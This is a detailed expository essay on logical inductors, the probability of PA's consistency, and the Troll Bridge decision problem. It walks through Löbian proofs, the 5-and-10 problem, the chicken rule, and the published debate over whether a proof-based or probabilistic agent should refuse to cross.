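Such theorems can be misleading evidence. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner who updates by conditioning on whatever has just been proved. It shows that someone who chooses which implications to prove can push the reasoner's probability for a sentence not yet proved or disproved far up or down. Suppose the reasoner gives A a probability of 1/2 and treats ten other sentences as independent coin flips. A proof that A implies the first of them rules out the cases where A is true and that sentence is false, so the probability of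 A falls to 1/3. After proofs that A implies all ten, it is 1/1025. If the proofs instead showed that each of the ten implies A, it would be 1024/1025.

The manipulator never runs out of consequences to point out, because any sentence implies every theorem, including those the reasoner hasn't yet recognised as theorems. The essay's real-life example is the axiom of choice, which implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

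A logical inductor's prices converge for any deductive process, so no computable order of proofs can keep the price of Con(PA) oscillating forever. But the logical induction criterion does not require the price to converge to the same limit under two processes that list the same theorems in different orders.

In the algorithm described earlier, the price of Con(PA) can also move because of what traders earn elsewhere. The budget rule lets a trader who has made money on settled questions place larger orders for Con(PA). So if the traders who are best at predicting the outputs of programs also buy Con(PA), they will tend to raise its price. Deferring to these traders may be sensible, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that skill at predicting programs carries over to a question that no proof can answer.

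### How two inductors can disagree forever

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs two different inductors over PA from different classes of traders and shows that a mixture of two inductors' prices need not be an inductor. Inductors built with the logical induction algorithm can also permanently assign different probabilities to Con(PA), because the weights the algorithm gives the traders are arbitrary.

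Suppose we add a trader called Booster to the combined trader, at full weight with a budget of $30. Whenever the price p of Con(PA) is below $0.90, Booster buys 0.9 − p shares. As before, the combined trader can gain no more than $1 in total, and the other traders can lose no more than $2 between them. So in a surviving world where Con(PA) is true, Booster can't be more than $3 ahead. It makes more than 10 cents on every share in that world, so it never owns more than 30 shares. These cost less than $27, so its budget never runs out.

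Suppose the price of Con(PA) stayed below $0.89. Booster would buy at least a hundredth of a share every day and would eventually own more than 30 shares, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out every limit below $0.90. The new market is still a logical inductor, because its combined trader includes every efficient trader and has bounded losses.

A mirror-image trader, which sells Con(PA) whenever its price is above $0.10, gives a second inductor whose limit is at most 0.10. The argument is the same, except that it uses the surviving worlds in which Con(PA) is false. The two inductors receive the same theorems, but their limits differ by at least 0.8.

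Two Bayesians with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but two logical inductors that disagree about the consistency of PA never get decisive evidence. Still, it is hard to find a checkable claim they must disagree about. For every computable f, both assign probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols. The disagreement seems harmless if we only want to predict what programs will do.

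However, the price of Con(PA) can affect an inductor's expectations about itself. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) considers an inductor with one extra instruction: if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent, set all prices to 0 forever. Since PA is consistent, this never happens. But the instruction lets PA prove that every price has a limit, because the prices converge whether or not PA is consistent. For a tautology, PA proves that the limit is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's expected value for that limit therefore approaches its price for Con(PA). If that price converged to 0.1, the inductor would become almost certain of the tautology, yet expect its own final price for it to be about 0.1.

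A reader argues in a comment on the essay that expectations about particular future days don't have this problem. According to the reader, the price an inductor expects a sentence to have on such a day should, in the long run, be the same whether one supposes Con(PA) or its negation. The reader gives only a proof sketch, which drew no replies, and withdrew part of another argument in the same thread.

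Whether the disagreement is a defect depends on what the probability is used for. A mathematician would think a probability of 0.1 for Con(PA) was absurd, but the logical induction criterion gives no reason to prefer 0.9. This matters when an agent's payoff depends on Con(PA), as it does in the Troll Bridge problem.

### Earlier proposals

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true claim of the form "for every x, …" should approach certainty about it. Logicians call such a claim a Π1 sentence when a program can check each instance. Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence because it is the claim that, for every number x, x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Under Gaifman's condition, its probability would approach 1, as most mathematicians would want.

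Logical inductors can't satisfy this condition. According to Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, no computable method can if its probabilities are coherent in the limit. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a probability distribution that does satisfy it, but no program can approximate that distribution.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a related theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had written up the year before. The theorem is that if computable probabilities converge to 1 on all true Π1 sentences, they will be low for some true Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that …".

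A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let S be equivalent to "the price of S is below 0.01 on infinitely many days", which is a Π2 sentence. Suppose S is false. Then the price is always at least 0.01 from some day on. This is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability goes to 1. Since it implies that S is false, the price of S must go to 0, which is a contradiction. So S is true, and since its price is below 0.01 infinitely often, its limit is at most 0.01. The same construction works with any positive number in place of 0.01. An inductor that becomes certain of every true sentence like Con(PA) therefore also becomes nearly certain that some more complex true sentences are false.

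Ordinary probability theory requires A to be no more probable than B whenever A implies B. In 2014, Paul Christiano was among those who proposed relaxing this requirement until someone proves the implication. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen object that this doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof, and they use traders to constrain those probabilities.

Logical induction's answer for Con(PA) is close to that of Demski's 2012 proposal, which draws sentences at random and adds each one to a growing theory if it is consistent with those already there. Either Con(PA) or its negation might be drawn before anything that excludes it, so both have positive probability. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that draws random programs instead of sentences. A later method, in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, uses random draws in a similar way to keep the probability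 of every open sentence within fixed bounds, whatever order the proofs come in, and its probabilities also converge. Demski's original method is computable and coherent in the limit, like a logical inductor. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen claim that a logical inductor has the advantage of reaching reasonable probabilities before the proofs arrive, though no proof ever arrives for Con(PA).

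## The Troll Bridge problem and the proof against crossing

Abram Demski published the Troll Bridge problem in 2019, in the essay *Troll Bridge*, and credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can take a bridge, or it can go through the stream, which is worse. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the exact version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

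| Action | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who trusts PA would want the agent to cross.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Demski's agent chooses by looking for proofs in PA about where its actions lead. Let U be the utility it receives. Its rule is:

1. If PA proves "cross → U = 10", cross.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "stay → U = 10", stay.
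3. Otherwise, if PA proves "cross → U = 0", cross.
4. Otherwise, if PA proves "stay → U = 0", stay.
5. Otherwise, stay.

The agent goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest and takes the first action that provably yields the utility it is considering. PA can reason about this rule because programs, like proofs, can be coded as numbers. The rule refers to the agent's own action, which a program can do with a technique like the one Gödel used to build G.

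No machine could follow the rule exactly, since a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) accepts this in its general version of the agent because it seeks a definition of the best choice rather than a practical algorithm. A machine could run a version that only searches proofs up to some length. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that Löb's theorem has variants for such searches.

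### The 5-and-10 problem and the chicken rule

It may seem odd to search from the highest utility down. Why not just find a proof about each action and compare them? The 5-and-10 problem shows what can go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. Suppose it looks for a provable sentence that gives a utility to both actions, acts on the first one it finds, and happens to start with this sentence, S:

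(take 5 → U = 5) and (take 10 → U = 0)

If PA proves S, the agent takes the 5. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false and classical logic counts such a conditional as true. So if PA proves S, then S is true. This argument can be carried out in PA using the agent's code, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and the agent takes the 5.

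S is true of this agent, and PA has proved only true sentences, yet the agent has given up $5. Such a proof is called spurious, meaning that it makes an action look bad only because the agent won't take it. A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* distinguishes the Löbian step from the fact that a false premise implies everything. The agent acts on the proof of S, which makes S true.

The order of the search matters because PA also proves the sentence in which taking the 10 gives 10, and an agent that found that proof first would take the 10. In the discussion of *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, one participant expects the agent to do so in simple cases, but thinks a spurious proof is more likely to turn up first as the agent's world gets more complicated. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* considers another solution, which is to keep the agent's source code out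 of the proof system so that the system can't prove □S → S. This separates the agent from the world it reasons about, so it could no longer work out what follows from other people reading its code.

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes that action. Suppose the agent begins by checking whether PA proves that it won't take the 10. PA can prove from the rules of the game that taking the 10 gives 10. If PA also proved S, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and S would be false. So PA proves that □S implies *not* S, and PA cannot prove S if it is consistent.

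Demski's agent has no separate chicken rule, but its search order has much the same effect. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't cross. Then PA would also prove "cross → U = 10", since a false premise implies anything, and the agent would cross at check 1. PA can verify this, so it would also prove that the agent crosses, which is a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it therefore never proves that the agent doesn't cross. Soares and Fallenstein use this kind of argument, which they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, to defend agents that search from the best outcome down.

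The protection works only because the agent acts on the result of its own search. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same procedure to evaluate a program that always outputs "Low", when "High" would be better than "Medium". PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, and the procedure may recommend "Medium".

### The proof, line by line

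The proof against crossing combines reasoning in PA about the agent's code with Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues used the same combination to obtain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their program FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates if PA proves that the other player will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays against itself, a proof in PA that it cooperates would make it cooperate. PA can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and it does.

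In Troll Bridge, let C be "the agent crosses" and let X be "C → U = −10". The following reasoning takes place inside PA, up to line 8.

1. Suppose □X, so PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also C.
3. The agent crosses only at check 1 or check 3. So PA proves C → U = 10, or it proves C → U = 0.
4. Either way, PA proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross: □¬C.
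5. Therefore PA is inconsistent: □⊥.
6. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that C → U = −10, which is X.
8. Lines 1 to 7 show that □X → X.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

*Troll Bridge* goes straight from the two utilities to the inconsistency of PA, "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10". But "C → U = 10" and "C → U = −10" don't contradict each other. Both are true if C is false, so together they give only line 4. A reader of the essay got stuck at this point and then supplied the missing steps:

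- □¬C gives □(C → U = 10), since a false premise implies anything.
- If PA proves C → U = 10, then PA proves that it does: □□(C → U = 10). This is fact (c) from the proof of Löb's theorem.
- Check 1 makes the agent cross if PA proves C → U = 10, and PA knows this from the code. So □□(C → U = 10) gives □C.
- □C and □¬C together give □⊥.

This is the argument used above in place of a chicken rule, now carried out inside PA. Line 5 therefore depends on the same search order that protects the agent in the 5-and-10 problem.

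### What the agent does

Once PA has proved X, a consistent PA can't also prove that crossing gives 10 or 0, because it would then prove ¬C and, by the steps above, a contradiction. Checks 1 and 3 therefore fail, and the agent doesn't cross. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so check 1 would succeed and the agent would cross. PA can prove both of these implications, so it proves that *the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent*.

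X is therefore not a spurious result like S. In the naive 5-and-10 case, PA refutes "the agent takes the 10", and the second half of S follows from that alone. But in Troll Bridge, "the agent stays" is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA does not prove. In the nonstandard models of PA where □⊥ holds, the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. X describes what happens in those models, and the chicken rule does not protect against it.

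A reader's comment on *Troll Bridge* gives a shorter argument for X, roughly as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent. More exactly, suppose the agent crosses at check 1. Then PA proves C → U = 10, and it also proves C, by verifying that check 1 succeeds. So PA proves U = 10, and hence Con(PA), since crossing gives 10 only if PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is then inconsistent. If the agent instead crosses at check 3, PA proves that crossing gives 0. Under the rules, crossing can give only 10 or −10, so PA proves ¬C and is again inconsistent, which means the bridge explodes in both cases.

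This version does not use the assumption that PA proves crossing is bad. So for this agent, the conclusion does not depend on the seemingly circular reasoning in the Löbian proof.

The agent would have refused to cross even if PA had not proved X, because it crosses only if it can prove that crossing leads to a good outcome, and that would require a proof of Con(PA). Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when one would expect it to be unsure. He does not object to the refusal itself.

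### Using Löb's theorem inside an assumption

The researcher Stuart Armstrong found what looked like a gap in Demski's proof. *Troll Bridge* makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. It first supposes that the agent crosses, derives □X → X under that supposition, and applies Löb's theorem before dropping it. But Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □X → X outright. Armstrong pointed out that one can't in general go from

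A → (□B → B)  to  A → B.

If A is □B → B, the first formula is trivially true, and the step would give (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is ⊥, □B → B is Con(PA), so the step would give Con(PA) → ⊥, and PA would prove its own inconsistency.

The numbered proof above avoids the problem by dropping, at line 7, the supposition that the agent crosses. Line 8 is then □X → X with no supposition left, so Löb's theorem applies. The repair is possible because X begins with "if the agent crosses". Demski's order yields C → (□X → (C → U = −10)). The first condition C is redundant, so this is equivalent to □X → (C → U = −10), which is □X → X. Armstrong's counterexample doesn't have this form.

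Armstrong also gave a condition under which the step from A is valid. It is enough to show A → (□_A B → B), where □_A B means that PA proves B with A as an extra axiom. Let A be C and let B be "U = −10". A proof of "U = −10" with C as an extra axiom is equivalent to a proof of C → U = −10 in PA, so □_A B is □X. The condition becomes C → (□X → U = −10), which lines 1 to 6 establish. The proofs for agents with probabilities, which Demski later added to the essay, suppose □X first.

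### Does the result depend on the agent's code?

Armstrong also objects that the argument seems to depend on a detail of the agent. If the last line were "otherwise, cross", the agent could cross without having proved anything, and crossing would no longer show that PA is inconsistent.

This change makes no difference to the five-line agent. Under the rules of the problem, staying gives 0, so PA proves "stay → U = 0", and the agent never gets past check 4. But the objection does hold for some agents, such as the same agent with checks 3 and 4 deleted and crossing as the default. If PA is sound, it proves neither that crossing gives 10 nor that staying does, so this agent reaches its last line, crosses and gets 10.

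Demski answers that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, since nobody could know in advance which default to choose. He also proposes a different troll, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by reaching its last line. He says he has not checked the proof for this variant in detail, but it does go through. Line 3 now has a third case, in which the agent crosses by default and the troll's new rule gives U = −10 directly. The other two cases lead to □⊥ as before, so PA again proves □X → X, and hence X. The agent with the deleted checks still crosses, because it never looks for proofs of −10, and the troll blows up the bridge.

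The order of the first two checks matters more than the default. Suppose the agent checks whether staying gives 10 before it checks whether crossing does. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that staying gives 10, and the agent would stay. So this agent crosses only if PA is consistent. PA can prove this conditional, so it proves that crossing gives 10. It doesn't prove that staying gives 10, because it would then have to prove that the agent crosses, and therefore Con(PA). The agent therefore crosses and receives 10.

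Armstrong and Demski missed this case. Armstrong described an agent that tries every utility from highest to lowest, and said that neither the default nor the order of the actions mattered. He thought the Löbian proof failed for this agent. Demski replied with an argument meant to cover every order, and Armstrong accepted it. When staying comes first, however, Demski's argument shows only that PA proves that PA proves that staying gives 10. Demski treats this as a proof that staying gives 10, but PA does not allow the step from □□ to □.

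Demski's more general reply, that one can adapt the troll to the agent, still works here. Now the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves its own inconsistency, which a sound PA never does. Suppose the agent, which checks staying first, crosses this bridge. Then PA has proved that crossing is safe. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent crosses unless its earlier check on staying succeeds. That check could succeed only if PA proved that the agent crosses. PA would then prove that the crossing is safe, and hence Con(PA), so it would be inconsistent. PA therefore proves that either the agent crosses safely or □⊥ holds. A safe crossing means that PA does not prove □⊥, so PA has proved □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □⊥, and the bridge explodes. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that crossing gives −10, and if PA is sound, this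 agent stays off the bridge too.

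## Why confidence in consistency does not by itself make an agent cross

The five-line agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing pays, so it can never take a good bet on something unproved. An agent with probabilities can. Suppose it gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99, which is a possible limit for a logical inductor's price, and suppose that crossing has no bearing on whether PA is consistent. Then the expected value of crossing is

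0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8,

while staying gives 0. The agent doesn't even need to be confident. If its probability for Con(PA) is p, crossing is worth 20p − 10, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5.

Readers of *Troll Bridge* proposed this solution in the comments. One expected an agent confident of its consistency to cross because of the expected utility, and added that surviving would give it outside evidence of its consistency. Another thought the agent refused to cross because it was too cautious, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't weigh a small risk against a large gain. This seems sensible, because people rely on arithmetic every day without a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and nobody thinks them reckless.

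### A Löbian problem that probabilities do avoid

The idea that probabilities get around Löb's theorem also has a precedent. Suppose an agent that acts only on proofs in PA wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. That means proving □X → X for sentences X that nobody has proved yet. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a conditional only if it also proves X. The agent can therefore guarantee this only for successors with weaker axioms than its own, and their successors would have to be weaker still.

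An agent with probabilities doesn't need the guarantee, because it can expect its successor to choose well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's counterpart, with "PA proves X" replaced by "X has a probability of at least 0.9", would be that if a reasoner proves "if X has a probability of at least 0.9, then X", it proves X.

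Let X be 0 = 1. A reasoner that knows how its own probabilities behave can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. This disproves the "if" part of the conditional, so the reasoner can prove the conditional. If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, the reasoner would then prove 0 = 1 as well, so the counterpart fails for any consistent reasoner of this kind. PA can't make the same argument about provability, because it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

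This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't establish that such agents will trust their successors. In 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced a theory of probability that can refer to itself, but said the problem would remain open until someone had a computable version and had shown a self-modifying agent using it. Demski and colleagues go further, proving that under certain assumptions, an agent that asks which action it would have wanted to commit to in advance never strictly prefers to modify its later self. The agent only has to know which decision rule its later self will follow, not what it will do.

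The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best choice. The results are presented as sketches, and a similar result for agents based on logical induction is only conjectured.

### What the agent conditions on

The calculation that gave 9.8 used the same probability for Con(PA) whether or not the agent crosses. An agent that uses conditional expectations instead averages the payoffs of crossing using its probabilities given that it crosses. Its probability for Con(PA) conditional on crossing can be very different from 0.99.

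The following table compares two agents that both assign probability 0.99 to Con(PA) and 0.002 to crossing. Crossing and consistency are independent under the first agent's probabilities but not under the second's.

| Case | Payoff | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA consistent, agent stays | 0 | 0.98802 | 0.99 |
| PA inconsistent, agent stays | 0 | 0.00998 | 0.008 |
| PA inconsistent, agent crosses | −10 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
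| PA consistent, agent crosses | +10 | 0.00198 | 0 |

The first agent's conditional expectation for crossing is (0.00198 × 10 − 0.00002 × 10) / 0.002, which is 9.8 again. The second agent is as confident as the first that PA is consistent, but it thinks that it would cross only if PA were inconsistent, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

Raising the agent's confidence in Con(PA) wouldn't make it cross. If it gave Con(PA) a probability of 0.999999 but still gave probability 0 to crossing while PA is consistent (the last row), it would consider crossing less likely but would still expect −10 from it. To expect anything better, it would have to give some probability to crossing while PA is consistent, which the Löbian proof rules out.

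### The proof for an agent with probabilities

*Troll Bridge* also contains a version of the proof for an agent with probabilities. Let P be the agent's probability distribution. The agent goes through these rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. The agent needs them because calculating a conditional expectation requires dividing by the probability of the action, which is impossible when that probability is 0. The troll in this version blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

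The proof assumes that P gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, however long the refutation, so the agent is logically omniscient. It also assumes that P obeys the laws of probability, and that PA can prove both of these facts about P. Proving them requires a formula that defines P, but not a program that computes it. Finally, it assumes that PA can prove what the agent's rules are, that staying gives 0, and that the troll behaves as described.

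As before, let C be "the agent crosses" and let X be "C → U = −10". The first six lines take place inside PA.

1. Suppose □X. Then PA refutes "C and U is not −10", so P gives that sentence probability 0. If P(C) is above 0, the conditional expectation of crossing is therefore exactly −10.
2. PA also proves that staying gives 0. So if P(stay) is above 0, the conditional expectation of staying is 0.
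3. Suppose also C. Rule 2 never leads to crossing, and rule 3 would have chosen to stay, because 0 is more than −10. So the agent crossed by rule 1.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. Lines 3 and 4 show that C → U = −10, which is X.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Since PA proves X, the reasoning in lines 1 and 2 applies to the agent's actual probabilities. As long as P(C) is above 0, crossing is worth −10 and the agent stays.

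This proof does not use the probability of Con(PA). Armstrong's point about probabilities does not affect the proof either, since □X still means that PA proves X, not that X is probable. The problem of trusting a successor arose because the agent demanded a proof, and an agent that uses probabilities can drop that demand. In Troll Bridge, PA proves X whether or not the agent asks for a proof, and an agent that respects proofs must then give X probability 1.

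Demski considers an agent that crosses when the two expectations are equal. He changes the troll so that it also punishes crossing after a tie, and says the proof then works as before. But the original troll is enough, because supposing □X makes the expectations −10 and 0, which rules out a tie.

### When the troll's trigger amounts to inconsistency

The troll in the original problem blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The troll in the probabilistic version reacts to rule 1 instead. The two trolls behave alike if P gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes and positive probability to every other sentence, and PA can prove that it does.

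Under these conditions, the agent crosses by rule 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, it refutes every sentence, including C, so P(C) = 0 and the agent crosses by rule 1. Conversely, suppose that P(C) = 0. Since P assigns 0 only to refuted sentences, PA refutes C. PA can prove that this refutation exists, that P(C) is therefore 0, and that rule 1 makes the agent cross. So PA also proves C, which makes it inconsistent.

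This restricts the agent's joint probabilities. PA has proved X, so rule 3 never leads to crossing, and PA can prove that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. If the agent gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99, it must give crossing a probability of 0.01. All of that 0.01 belongs to the case where PA is inconsistent and the agent crosses, so the case where PA is inconsistent and the agent stays has probability 0.

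The dependent column of the table gives that last case 0.008, so it doesn't describe Demski's omniscient agent. It could describe a more limited agent facing the original troll. If PA were inconsistent, such an agent might not find a contradiction before it has to choose, and it would then stay. Crossing is worth −10 to both agents.

If P assigns probability 0 to some sentences that PA does not refute, C may be one of them. The agent then crosses by rule 1 even though PA is consistent, and the new troll blows up the bridge, whereas the original troll would have let the agent pass. The proof of X still holds, but the agent doesn't stay. This matters for logical inductors, which can assign probability 0 on a particular day to a sentence that PA never refutes.

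The match also depends on what it means to respect logic if PA is inconsistent. Demski points out in the comments that the two halves of the definition then conflict, because an inconsistent PA both proves and refutes every sentence. An agent can satisfy one half by giving every sentence probability 0, or the other by giving every sentence probability 1, but it can't satisfy both. His proof uses probability 0. If the agent instead gave every sentence probability 1 when PA was inconsistent, P(C) would be 1, rule 1 would not apply, and inconsistency would no longer set off the new troll.

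### Why the size of the loss doesn't matter

The agent uses the value −10 only to compare it with 0. Demski replaces it with −0.000001, and the same proof still works. The agent then turns down a chance of gaining 10 to avoid losing a millionth of a point.

If consistency were independent of crossing, a 0.99 probability of Con(PA) would make crossing worth almost 9.9 with this smaller loss. An agent should then cross even if it thought PA almost certainly inconsistent, provided it gave Con(PA) a probability above about one in ten million. So caution about a bad outcome can't explain the refusal.

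The same is true of the dependent agent in the table. With the smaller loss, it would cross if it gave "PA consistent, agent crosses" a probability of more than two in ten billion. But PA's proof of X makes that probability exactly 0, so no prize, however large, would make the agent cross.

Demski thinks that the probabilistic agent, unlike the proof-based one, makes the wrong choice. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he writes that he would have no complaint if the argument applied only to agents that thought PA was likely to be inconsistent. He objects because the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial probabilities are.

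### An agent that is still uncertain

The proof assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, but the agents that most need to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences are not. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader expected an agent confident in consistency to cross, and Demski replied that a proof still holds for an uncertain agent. If the Löbian proof works, the agent will become certain of its conclusion once it finds the proof, however uncertain it was before.

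When the essay had only the proof for the five-line agent, a reader objected that this Löbian proof doesn't work for an uncertain agent. The proof infers that if the agent crosses, PA has proved something good about crossing. The reader said an uncertain agent could cross without such a proof, because a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of success is enough. The reader was right about that proof. Demski then added the probabilistic proof, which closes this gap for omniscient agents because it doesn't assume that the agent needs a proof to cross. It shows only that an agent for which PA proves X will not cross by comparing expectations.

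The reader later sharpened the objection, focusing on the meaning of □. If □X means that PA proves X, line 1 fails for a limited agent. The agent may not have found the proof, so it may still expect crossing to go well and cross by rule 3. If □X means that the agent's search finds a proof of X, line 1 holds. But a limited search can find only finitely many theorems, and the reader thought Löb's theorem could not apply to such a weak system.

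Demski accepted the second meaning but said that Löb's theorem still applies. The search is limited, but the reasoning about it takes place in PA, which has no such limit. He cited Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, for a version of the theorem that covers limited searches.

Limiting the proof search does add a requirement. The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem builds a sentence S, proves it, and then uses the fact that PA proves □S. If □ refers to a limited search, that step works only if the proof of S is short enough for the search to find. Demski concedes that the argument needs further assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

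An agent whose search is too short can therefore cross and get 10. X is then false, because the agent crossed and U was not −10. If PA is sound, it does not prove X in this case, so the agent hasn't overlooked a proof. Whether the Löbian proof exists depends on whether the agent would find it.

This suggests that an agent might do better by thinking less. Another reader proposed an agent that notes that it is generally reasonable, concludes that crossing will probably be fine, and decides to stop thinking about the subject. Demski replies that this requires a rule for when to stop, and that the obvious rules don't work. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent might already have found it by the time it considers stopping. If it stops much earlier, it acts on probabilities it has hardly begun to work out. This is a serious problem for a logical inductor, because its early prices can be almost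 anything.

The same reader then suggested letting the agent find the proof, recognise it as harmful, and restore its earlier beliefs with that line of thought marked as forbidden. Demski doubts that the agent can really return to its earlier state, because it might work out what it had forgotten from the prohibition.

Forgetting can also come too late. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever realises this. An agent that realises it and then restores its earlier beliefs no longer knows which action is rewarded, and the being still punishes it for taking the wrong one.

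## Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

If refusing to cross is the right decision, the proof against crossing needs no remedy. Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent's reasoning, while others blamed the problem. Demski thinks the agent that uses probabilities is wrong to refuse, but he conceded part of his argument in the discussion.

### What an observer may infer

Anyone who knows the five-line agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge can infer that PA is inconsistent, and should expect an explosion. The agent also knows its own code, so one reader argued that it reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is, and that a disappointing result doesn't prove otherwise. The reader compared it to an agent that acts only if it is certain that its logic is consistent. Such an agent would never act, but only because it can't have that certainty.

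This is a good defence of X, the claim that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. PA proves X, so anyone who trusts PA should accept it, but it doesn't follow that the agent should base its choice on X. Another reader replied that the observer's inference is right for someone reasoning about the agent from outside, but that the agent shouldn't use it while deciding. If you see your neighbour leave with an umbrella, you can infer that the forecast is bad, but your neighbour can't improve the forecast by leaving the umbrella at home. Demski agreed that this was the problem he was trying to point out.

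The outside view doesn't always favour the agent, either. The essay *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes the alternatives an agent considers while choosing from those we consider when judging whether another agent should have acted differently. To judge a decision procedure, it asks whether a different agent would have done better. By that standard the refusal looks bad. If PA is consistent, a program that always outputs "cross", without reasoning, gets 10 from the original troll. The troll applies the same rule to both programs, so the agent's defenders can't say that the troll singles out their agent.

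### Acting as if one controlled arithmetic

Demski's main objection to the proof-based agent is that it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He says that his judgment of such agents depends almost entirely on whether this is unreasonable. Some defenders of these agents have told him that reasoning this way makes perfect sense in Troll Bridge, and that the problem is therefore unfair.

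Consistency is a fixed mathematical fact, but that alone does not show that the agent has no control over it. The agent's action and payoff are also fixed, since they follow from the code of the agent and the troll. If an agent could not control any fixed fact, it would have nothing to decide. The essay *Controlling Constant Programs* accepts that an agent can control a program that takes no input, even though the program's output is already determined.

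A better objection, from one reader, is that PA's consistency controls the agent's behaviour, not the other way round. What PA proves determines what the agent's search finds, and this determines what the agent does. Demski agreed. He claims only that the agent *chooses* as if its behaviour controlled PA's consistency.

Another reader doubted even that. The reader imagined a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. The reader suggested adding a causal order to logic, so that an agent could accept only proofs in which its action causes the payoff. This might well block the proof against crossing, which goes from the action back to an inconsistency that must have produced it. But the reader only sketched the idea and didn't explain which mathematical facts cause which.

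A ban on backward reasoning could also rule out arguments that seem sane. Imagine a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves it safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that the bridge is safe, so the bridge is safe, so it should cross. The reply was that the agent doesn't need this argument. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it without mentioning the agent's action.

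The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. This doesn't justify backward reasoning either. If an agent knows that a bridge is unsafe and that it won't cross, it also knows that the bridge is safe if and only if it crosses, because both halves of that statement are false, but it still shouldn't cross.

One reader defended refusing to cross by accepting that the agent can control whether PA is consistent, and argued that everything else can too. PA would be inconsistent if a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling, or if an agent did something that its source code implies it won't do. Demski answered that PA proves "not both A and not A" for every A. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore be certain that the ball won't do both without being certain of Con(PA), which is a claim about the code numbers of proofs.

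However, he had no direct objection to the idea that an agent controls whether PA is consistent by doing what PA proves it won't do. His indirect objections were that it seems absurd to be certain that the bridge will explode, especially if the only reason to think so is that one thinks so, and that agents that reason this way get poor results.

### Smoking Lesion

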